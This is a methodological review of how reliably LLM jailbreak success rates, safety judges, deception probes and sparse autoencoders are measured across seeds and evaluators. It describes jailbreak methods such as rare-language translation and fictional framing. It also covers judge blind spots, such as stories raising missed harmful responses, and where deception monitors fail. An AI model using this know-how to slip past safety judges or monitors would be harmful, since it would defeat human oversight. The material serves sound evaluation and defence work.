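In their main benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with the same 50 requests. They used three evaluators. The first counted a response as a success if it contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases. The others were a classifier trained on human preferences and the Qwen3 model applying StrongREJECT criteria. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models, and for the test that sent unmodified requests to Llama 2.

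| Attack or test | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Unmodified requests, 100 responses each | 100 | 80 | 50 |

The low-resource language attack translates each request into four languages that are rare in training data. It ranked first of the eight attacks when success meant a response without refusal phrases, and last when the Qwen3 evaluator judged success. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which avoids refusal phrases but doesn't help anyone carry out the request.

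The 100% in the last row likewise means only that every request got at least one response without a listed phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent. In an informal review, one of the researchers estimated the real success rate at about 42%, close to the Qwen3 figure.

The evaluators may disagree partly because they didn't check the same responses. When an attack produced several responses, the phrase list was applied to all of them, but the trained classifier evaluated only the one that a separate scoring model selected. The classifier could therefore miss a successful response that the scoring model didn't select.

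### The seed inside an attack's search

The repeated attempts discussed so far are all part of one attack. A rerun starts the whole attack again to check whether it gets the same result. Reruns matter most for attacks that contain a random search. Such an attack typically starts from randomly chosen prompts, alters them at random, keeps the ones that score best and repeats. The seed determines the starting prompts and the alterations, and each step builds on the previous one, so two seeds can lead to quite different final prompts. Greedy decoding in the model under attack does not remove this randomness.

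Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran one search against Vicuna-7B three times with different seeds, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard set. The search succeeded on 74% of the requests on average. They compared the successes of each pair of runs using the correlation *φ*, which is 1 if both runs break exactly the same requests and 0 if their successes are unrelated. The average *φ* was 0.62.

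If both runs have success rate *a*, the share of requests on which they disagree is

$$D = 2a(1-a)(1-\varphi)$$

With *a* = 0.74 and *φ* = 0.62, this is 14.6%, so the outcome changes for about 15 of the 100 requests, roughly seven in each direction. If the requests vary independently, the success rate has a standard deviation of only about 2.7 points, by the formulas used earlier for refusal rates.

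Counting a request as broken when either of the two runs succeeds would raise the rate from 74% to about 81%, because the second run then serves as another attempt instead of a check on the first. A paper that reports the best of several seeds for each request has likewise given the attack more attempts.

Most of the disagreement came from the search. When the judge labelled the same responses twice, *φ* was 0.926, which corresponds to a changed label for about three requests in 100. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 saved prompts with greedy decoding, the text of 6.3% of the responses changed, which they attribute to different batches.

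The reruns also changed what the study could conclude about defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed examined whether different safeguards, such as filters and classifiers, fail on the same requests. The correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding one safeguard that blocked almost everything. Two attacks on a model with no safeguard had a similar correlation, 0.62, so much of the agreement between safeguards probably arises because some requests are easier than others, rather than from a shared weakness. In their statistical model, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeded.

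Reusing a seed can create false agreement between results. In an earlier version of the study, attacks on different safeguards shared the same random draws. When a safeguard had no effect on the search, the program repeated the search it had run against another safeguard. The two safeguards appeared to fail on the same requests because the attacks were the same.

A tester can avoid the search's randomness by saving the final prompts and resending them. JailbreakBench publishes such prompts, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that randomness changed their success rate by at most 1 to 3% on some models accessed through an API. But resending a prompt doesn't always test the same model. GCG prompts originally worked on 44 to 50% of requests for GPT-3.5, depending on the source of the requests. After the prompts were released, their success rate on GPT models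 fell to about 5%, probably because safety patches had changed the models.

### Rebuilding published attacks

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, tested how well published success rates hold when someone else writes the attack code. In their system, AI agents read a jailbreak paper, write a program for the attack and check it against the paper's description. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, using the original code for 22 of them. Fang and colleagues then tested each attack with the original paper's data, target model and judge where possible.

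The new success rates averaged 0.26 points above the published ones, because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. Eighteen of the 30 results were within 5 points of the published rate. Gaps of that size could be ordinary variation between runs, and Fang and colleagues caution against treating their results as exact.

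The procedure also helped bring the average gap close to zero. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent looked for mistakes and revised the program, and the system kept the revision unless the success rate fell. Attacks that exceeded the published rate were not reviewed this way. The revisions reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without them, the average gap over all 30 attacks would still have been small, at about −1.5 points.

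The larger gaps mostly came from details that papers leave out, such as default settings, the exact prompt format and retry rules. The attack that beat its published rate by 20 points did so partly because the new version retried more persistently after invalid or refused responses. Each retry is another attempt, so omitting the retry rule hides extra attempts. For the attack that fell 16 points short, the agents found that the main logic already matched the original. Fang and colleagues suspect that differences in message formatting and maximum response length caused the gap.

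Agents rebuilt stronger attacks when they had the original code. For five attacks that they rebuilt both ways, the average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. The published average was 77.0%, so the versions built with the code exceeded the published result instead of reproducing it.

### Problems at each stage of an evaluation

In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) trace similar problems through the whole evaluation, which they divide into choosing the requests, running the attack and evaluating the responses. The paper shares three authors with the 2025 study of sampling.

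The sets of requests are small. Most contain 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only 40 to 159 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. That interval reflects uncertainty about the success rate on new requests of the same kind. The rate would vary less if the attack were rerun on the same 150 requests, because their difficulty would not change.

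The paper tests how much small software choices affect the attack stage. The researchers ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and varied the prompt template, the filter for forbidden tokens and the numerical precision. Five reasonable versions gave success rates between 71% and 85%. Leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, reduced the rate to 47%.

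Some of the 14-point range may be chance. If GCG varies between seeds as much as the search that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, five runs of identical software would typically span about 6 points. A test on Llama 2, which begins each response with an invisible whitespace token, found a difference too large to explain by chance. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests when the attack software accounted for the token and 63% when it didn't. The mistake causes no error message, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model was more robust than it is.

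Most evaluations use greedy decoding, while real chatbots usually sample. Papers also compare attacks that get one response with attacks that get thousands, and they use different judges and response lengths. Beyer and colleagues recommend holding either the budget or the success rate constant when comparing attacks. If the success rate is fixed, the better attack needs fewer responses or less computation to reach it.

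Attacks are expensive to run, so small tests let researchers try more ideas. Fifty requests can be enough to show that an attack works if it succeeds on nearly all of them. But fifty are too few to separate two attacks whose success rates differ by 5 points, because that gap is only two or three successes.

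## How much of the variation comes from the judge?

Running a judge again on the same responses usually changes the overall score by less than a percentage point, but switching to another judge can multiply the score. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured both effects on 900 saved Qwen2.5-7B responses to jailbreak prompts. All the judges used the same instructions and labelled each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the responses three times, its labels disagreed on 12.1% of them, but the share it labelled as compliance stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. Across eight judges, that share ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

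When a judge gives different verdicts on the same text, the variation is random error. It raises the score on some responses and lowers it on others, so it mostly cancels over a large set, and averaging repeated verdicts shrinks it further. Systematic error is a tendency to mislabel the same kind of response in the same direction, so it recurs when the test is repeated. For example, a judge might label harmful instructions as harmless when they appear inside a story.

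The small movement in the Gemini scores is about what random error should produce. A two-to-one split among three verdicts implies a variance of about 1/3 for that response. The labels split on about 109 responses, so the standard deviation of the total is at most √(109/3), or six responses (0.7 percentage points).

### Sampling, serving and parsing

A judge that samples its verdict can label the same text differently each time, which is why byte-identical responses received mixed labels in Larsen's study of refusals. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) isolated this effect in *The Great Pretender*, using Llama Guard models as judges. At judge temperature 0, repeating the verdict ten times never changed the attack success rate. At temperature 1, requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful" lowered the success rate by 15 to 54 percentage points.

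Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row exaggerates the effect. A response that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time, so the rule turns random disagreement into a systematic undercount of harmful responses. Counting a response as harmful if it gets even one harmful verdict in ten would cause an overcount. The test set also had only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop means little.

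Setting a judge's temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the randomness from its verdicts. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 judge models compare pairs of responses and pick the safer one or call a tie. Between repeated runs at temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2% and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. Seven other judges changed between 0.1% and 1.6%, and Mixtral 8x7B changed none. The share of comparisons won by each model being judged moved by at most 0.6 percentage points. They attribute the changes partly to batching and the choice of kernels.

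These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and how often a judge agrees with itself depends heavily on the task. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of general answer quality. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

Finally, a program turns the judge's output into a label. A fixed parsing rule adds no randomness, but two laboratories may use different rules. In seven responses in Bin Safi's data, the model refused the request in its reasoning but gave no visible answer. One program counted these as refusals and another as gibberish. That difference alone can move the non-refusal rate by 0.8 points, more than rerunning the judge usually does.

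### What Cohen's kappa measures

Testers often validate a judge by the share of responses on which it agrees with people. That share can be high for a useless judge. If 90 of 100 responses are refusals, a judge that labels everything as a refusal agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label, then

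$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the example, the expected agreement is 1 × 0.9, so kappa is 0.

Kappa can still fail to reveal that a judge consistently errs in one direction. Bin Safi found that Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini on 78.0% of labels for a second set of 900 responses, from Gemma 3 12B. The two judges' label counts imply a chance agreement of 59.9%, so kappa is 0.181/0.401, or 0.45, which is moderate agreement. But the Llama judge labelled no response as compliance, so it missed all 128 that Gemini had found. It used greedy decoding, so it would make almost exactly the same mistakes on every run.

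A judge's agreement with itself can differ widely from its agreement with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers to general questions, showing each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would prefer each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B had a self-agreement score of 0.992 out of 1 but favoured one position about 69% of the time.

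### One set of responses, four success rates

Precision and recall show the direction of a judge's errors. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 responses that three people had labelled. The published counts imply that the labellers marked about 270 of the responses (45%) as harmful. The last column of the table gives the share of responses each judge flagged, calculated using this figure.

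| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier was trained for this task, while the other three are small general models given a short instruction. Gao did not tune that instruction and showed the judges only the first 512 tokens of each response, so better prompting might raise their recall. Differences this large can easily reverse a ranking of attacks, as the choice of evaluator did in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues.

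If a tester knows a judge's precision and recall, the true rate follows from

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Gao recommends multiplying a judge's reported rate by its precision alone. This works for the HarmBench classifier, where it lowers the rate from 53% to 44%. Qwen2.5-7B's main error is missing harmful responses, so its reported rate is already far too low, and the correction lowers it further.

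Precision measured on one set of responses also may not apply to another. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in this test. If only 5% of responses were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 24% instead of 83.5%, because most flagged responses would come from the much larger harmless group.

### Style changes the verdict

Recall can also change when the same content is written in another style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news or stories. A person who hadn't seen the original labels relabelled the rewritten versions, and the new labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the responses were.

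The story versions raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed, from 0.12 to 0.36, or from 6 to 18 of the 50 harmful examples. The rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70 for ShieldGemma and from 0.02 to 0.12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harmful stories, but it wrongly flagged more harmless ones. All the judges ran at temperature 0, so these changes came from the story style.

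This error matters especially for attack success rates because many jailbreaks ask for a story. In Bin Safi's first set, Gemini found 26 compliant responses to prompts with a fictional frame. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of them as compliance, and usually called compliant responses evasive. An attack that relies on fiction would therefore look much weaker under those judges than one that asks directly.

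Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found a similar problem with apologies. They paired each response with a copy that began with an apology but was otherwise identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy as safer almost every time. When GPT-4 Turbo compared responses from two different models, adding an apology to one model's responses shifted that model's win rate by 15 points. Rerunning the judge without the apology shifted win rates by only 0.5 points.

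The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that judges of agent behaviour reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewording of a safety policy as to real changes in its meaning.

### The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

Developers usually validate judges on ordinary responses, but attacks can produce strange or garbled ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges perform when the attack, the model under attack or the topic is new. They ran five attacks on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. One attack sent each request unchanged and sampled several responses.

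A trained version of the StrongREJECT judge first scored every response, and people labelled only those it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 responses, and paid labellers did another 4,272. The team checked 90 of the paid labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

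People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful, so more than three-quarters of the apparent successes in this collection were false positives. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts match this reading.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unchanged requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't help much. JailJudge's score for separating Llama's harmful responses from its harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

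The paper's conclusion that judges do little better than chance in tests of attacks is too broad, because the human labels cover only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which most judges label correctly. The same HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test. The audit better supports the claims that judges share weaknesses and that a flag from one judge is weak evidence of a successful attack. It can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it didn't flag.

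The false positives mattered most for Best-of-N, the attack that repeats a request with random changes to its text. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This affects later studies that run the attack with only an automatic judge, but it does not undermine the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues checked their successes by hand.

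The audit also found that human harmfulness ratings did not rise consistently as attacks optimised their prompts, so some apparent progress during a search may come from judge error. But the filter probably hides some real progress, because the labelled data would leave out refusals, and turning a refusal into a harmful answer is a large gain.

### How repeated attempts magnify false positives

When an attack counts as successful if any one of many responses is judged harmful, the judge's false positives can inflate the measured success rate. The earlier formula for success within *K* attempts gives the chance of at least one false positive if *p* is replaced with the judge's false positive rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time. The attack would therefore appear to succeed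 on about 63% of requests even if the model refused all 100 attempts at each one. With 10,000 attempts per request, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million to keep the chance of a false success below 1%.

Repeated attempts produce the most false successes when the judge's errors are independent. If the errors all fall on 1% of requests, where the judge flags every response, then only 1% of requests produce a false success, however many attempts the attacker makes. Real judges are probably somewhere in between, since some kinds of text fool them more often than others. Attacks that use a judge's score to guide their search may produce more false successes than random sampling would, because the search can find and repeat text that fools the judge.

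An attack that stops at the first flagged response can also end on a false positive before it finds a real success. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and the errors are independent, five of them have a 71% chance of including at least one real success. For the same reason, multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision underestimates the true rate when requests have several flagged responses each.

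### How accurate newer judges are

The best newer judges agree with people much more often. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same language model for the five that needed one. JADES was the most accurate. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It matched the human labels for 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The first set may favour JADES because its developers built both, but JADES was also the most accurate on the second.

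Even with a false positive rate of 3.9%, 98% of requests would get at least one false success over 100 attempts if errors were independent. But the second set contained no refusals, so the rate should be much lower for a model that plainly refuses.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses three GPT-5.4-mini evaluators that check whether a response complies, stays relevant and contains the expected harmful details. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three checks. The combined verdict agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

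The effect on a reported success rate depends on the true rate *a*. With those error rates,

$$\text{reported rate} = 0.764\,a + 0.023\,(1-a)$$

A true rate of 50% appears as 39%, and a true rate of 1% appears as 3%. The judge understates true rates above about 9% and overstates those below it, so weak models look safer than they are and very safe models look less safe. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, but the audit by Schwinn and colleagues makes that assumption doubtful.

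*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) publishes an overall grade for each model but no breakdown by type of harm, partly because its judge's error rate is still above target.

### Which checks reduce which errors

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of its random error but not its systematic error. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the sampling temperature caused 38 to 100% of the variation between repeated scores. Lowering it to 0 barely changed how harshly each judge scored on average.

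A majority vote over several calls has the same limit, because it moves each label towards the judge's usual answer even when that answer is wrong. If a judge mislabels a response 10% of the time, a majority of three independent calls is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If it mislabels a response 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

Using several judges can reduce systematic error if they make different mistakes. If two judges each wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless response only 0.01% of the time. Over 100 attempts, requiring both to flag a response would lower the chance of a false success from 63% to 1%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges with partly opposite biases. The panel was more robust than most single judges, though apologies and the order of the responses still affected it.

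But the judges' errors are far from independent, so a panel can be unanimous and still wrong. Three of the judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested were 51 to 59% accurate overall, but only 17 to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

Human labels on a sample can reveal such shared errors. The sample should include responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because labels on flagged responses alone give precision but not recall. A hundred labelled flags are enough to estimate a precision of 80% to within about 8 points. Even a small review can change a conclusion. Kadadekar, for example, used one to trace 73% of candidate flips to scoring.

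People also disagree about borderline responses. In Bin Safi's first set, two people agreed on 85% of 40 responses, with a kappa of 0.80. When the sample was weighted to represent all 900 responses, the compliance rate was 27.1% using human labels and 16.5% using Gemini's. The weighted sample had an effective size of about 59 responses, so the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way.

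Testers can separate a change in the judge from a change in the model by saving the responses and scoring the same ones with every judge, which takes little extra work. They can also rescore old responses when a provider updates the judge. Bin Safi suggests publishing how often each judge used each label, since a judge that labels 180 responses as evasions and none as compliance should be checked by hand. Comparing judges this way shows how much the score depends on the choice of judge, but only human labels can show which judge is more accurate.

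## Do probe results depend on a random seed?

A probe's score barely depends on the seed when the test texts resemble the training texts, but depends on it more when the two sets of texts differ. In both cases, the choice of training examples can affect the score far more than the seed does. Methods that find structure in activations without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, are much more sensitive to the seed than probes are.

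### How a probe is built and scored

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. They ran about 200 factual statements through the model twice, instructing it to pretend to be an honest person in one run and a deceptive person in the other. For each statement in each run, they averaged the activation vectors that the model computed for each token at a chosen layer. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true.

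They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns an activation vector *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot x+b))}$$

Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights *w* and offset *b* until deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. The vector *w* is the probe's direction, because moving the activations along it raises the score fastest.

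Accuracy is the share of test texts whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold, such as 0.5. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. Suppose two deceptive texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would flag all four texts, so its accuracy would be only 0.5, but the AUC would still be 0.75.

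### Where a seed can act

A seed can determine which texts go into the training set and which into the test set, as well as the probe's starting weights. If the model writes the test texts, the sampling seed changes those texts too. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, sampled their test responses at temperature 1.

The starting weights hardly matter for regularised logistic regression, which minimises

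$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a deceptive text and −1 for an honest one, and *λ* sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This function is strictly convex, which means that halfway between any two different solutions, its value is lower than the average of its values at the two ends. If two solutions were both the best possible, the point halfway between them would be better still, which is a contradiction. So there is only one optimum, and training reaches it from any starting point if it runs for long enough.

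A linear probe needs a penalty on large weights to keep its result from depending on the random seed. With a few hundred texts and thousands of activations per text, some direction usually separates the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, scaling up the weights along that direction always lowers the loss, so there is no optimum to reach and the result depends on where training starts and stops. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes for 50 passes with no penalty to find out when a 1-billion-parameter model begins to represent moral distinctions during pretraining. For distinctions that depend on context, the estimate ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 over four seeds. In another experiment in the paper, the layer where the probe worked best changed with the probe's seed.

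A probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network. Its loss can have many local optima, so two seeds can produce different probes even with a regularization penalty and unlimited training.

Rounding in the forward pass also shifts the activations slightly, but this can change the probe's label only for texts near the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a text's distance from the decision boundary is |*w* · *x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖. Independent noise with standard deviation *σ* in each activation moves the text towards or away from the boundary by an amount that also has standard deviation *σ*. A text at a distance of *σ* would change label 16% of the time, and one at 3*σ* about once in 740 times. AUC is also stable, because it changes only when a deceptive text and an honest text have nearly equal scores.

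A probe can be accurate even when texts lie close to its decision boundary. Reblitz-Richardson added noise to activations until a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. Probes on three fine-tuned versions of the same model had peak accuracies of 74 to 75%, but the average noise they tolerated ranged from 5.63 to 7.38. These noise levels are far larger than a typical rounding error, so the experiment measures the margin for error rather than the effect of rounding.

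### Three seeds in MIRAGE

In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect when hidden instructions have tricked an agent into leaking passwords or other secrets in coded form. They trained the probe on eight of nine kinds of encoding, which included ciphers and acrostics, and tested it on the ninth. They repeated this until each kind had been the test, then averaged the nine AUCs.

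The average scores were almost the same for seeds 42, 123 and 456. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9980, 0.9971 and 0.9958. Mistral-7B varied the most, with 0.9805, 0.9785 and 0.9675, a standard deviation of 0.006. For every model tested with several seeds, the cosine similarity between the probe directions was at least 0.998, which means they were within about four degrees of each other. Because the probe was a regularised logistic regression, the small differences probably came from the training data. The paper describes one probe as trained on "seed-42 data", which suggests that the seed affected the examples.

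The choice of test examples mattered more than the seed. On 126 simulated agent tasks, a monitor that combined two probe signals had an AUC of 0.918. When Revankar and colleagues randomly split the tasks in half 50 times, using one half to design the monitor and the other to test it, the AUC was 0.913 ± 0.029. The spread of 0.029 is about five times the largest spread between seeds in the first experiment, although each test half contained only about 63 tasks.

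The number of false alarms can also vary between seeds when the AUC is stable. On 46 harmless tasks that involve encoding, such as explaining how Base64 works, the Mistral probe raised 8 to 10 false alarms (17% to 22%), depending on the seed. The difference is only two tasks, but it is more informative to someone who has to review every alarm than a change in the third decimal of the AUC.

### Larger seed effects on unfamiliar data

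*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProbeDrift, a set of tests for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The tests use data increasingly different from each probe's training data. The score is the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are discarded. A probe that ranks the answers perfectly scores 1, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0.

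Their main results use one seed, but they also trained one kind of probe, a small neural network, with five seeds on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five seeds. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Layer and test data | Trained on the same data set | Trained on a mix of other data sets | Trained only on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
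| Middle layer, SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Top layer, SciQ | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |
| Middle layer, average of three data sets | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

Seed variation was three to six times as large when the probe had trained only on a different task. This is likely because the training data determine how the probe treats similar texts but not unfamiliar ones, so its treatment of unfamiliar texts depends more on the seed.

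The top-layer probe shows the risk of using a single seed. In the original run, it was trained on a different task and scored −0.33 on SciQ, so it seemed to rank good answers below bad ones. Its average over five seeds was −0.02, which is no better or worse than chance.

Stacey and colleagues describe the variance across seeds as low and argue that it doesn't affect their main conclusion. They are right about the conclusion, since the middle-layer probe's average score fell by 0.36 between the first and last columns, far more than the seeds can explain. But small differences between methods on unfamiliar data are less certain. If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 from a single seed is weak evidence that one method is better.

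The probes also did poorly compared with an untrained method that uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer. For short answers from Llama, this method scored 0.57 in every setting. Only one trained method beat it on unfamiliar data, and only in the mildest of the four tests.

### The training instructions matter more than the layer

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens included in the average. They then used an analysis of variance to find how much each choice contributed to the differences in AUC. If *A* is the average AUC of all the probes, *A*<sub>g</sub> is the average for the *n*<sub>g</sub> probes that share one option *g*, and *A*<sub>i</sub> is the AUC of probe *i*, the share of variance that a choice explains is

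$$\frac{\sum_g n_g(A_g-A)^2}{\sum_i (A_i-A)^2}$$

The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The remaining 23.6% came from combinations of these choices and from anything else that varied. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

These percentages depend on the options tested. Natarajan and colleagues compared only three layers of Gemma, and a wider range might have made the choice of layer matter more. In ProbeDrift, moving from the middle layer to the top layer lowered the average score on short answers from 0.35 to −0.14 when the probe had trained on several data sets from a different task.

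The analysis also did not vary the seed as a separate factor. Any effect of the seed on the training of individual probes would be part of the remaining 23.6%. The effect of sampling the test responses would not be included, because a new sample changes the test for all the probes at once. The probes were scored on 50 responses from each of three data sets, half of them deceptive. With so few responses, an AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07 on each data set, so a new sample could change the AUC much more than retraining the probe would.

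### A repeatable probe can still fail

Seed tests cannot show whether a probe has learned the intended property. In MIRAGE, the probe for Phi-3.5-mini had an AUC of 1.000 on all nine encodings with all three seeds, but it also flagged all the harmless encoding tasks. It reliably detected that the model was encoding something, but could not distinguish harmless encoding, such as a lesson about Base64, from harmful encoding, such as the theft of a password.

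The same problem affects deception probes. With the standard instruction pair, Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.374 on a test in which models are under pressure to lie about facts they know. An AUC below 0.5 means that honest responses usually scored as more deceptive than lies. When they trained probes on examples from the ten test data sets, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. So the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the probe trained on simple facts responded to something else.

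Changing the instructions to a pair about lying under pressure raised the AUC on that test from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best deception-specific pair for each of the ten data sets raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797. This probably overstates the benefit, because the pairs were chosen using their test scores, and the best of many scores is partly due to luck. A single pair chosen on separate data raised the average only to 0.721.

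### Sparse autoencoders find different features

A probe starts with a property that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to discover what the activations represent. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i e_i$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i* and *z*<sub>i</sub> is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers hope to use such dictionaries to check models for dangerous knowledge or dishonest reasoning.

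Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the weights that detect the feature and for the weights that write it back. By this test, the autoencoders shared 42% of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

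Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function, which is not convex and has many local optima. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Many of the unmatched features still had clear meanings. Failing to find a deception feature in one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, because another seed might have found it.

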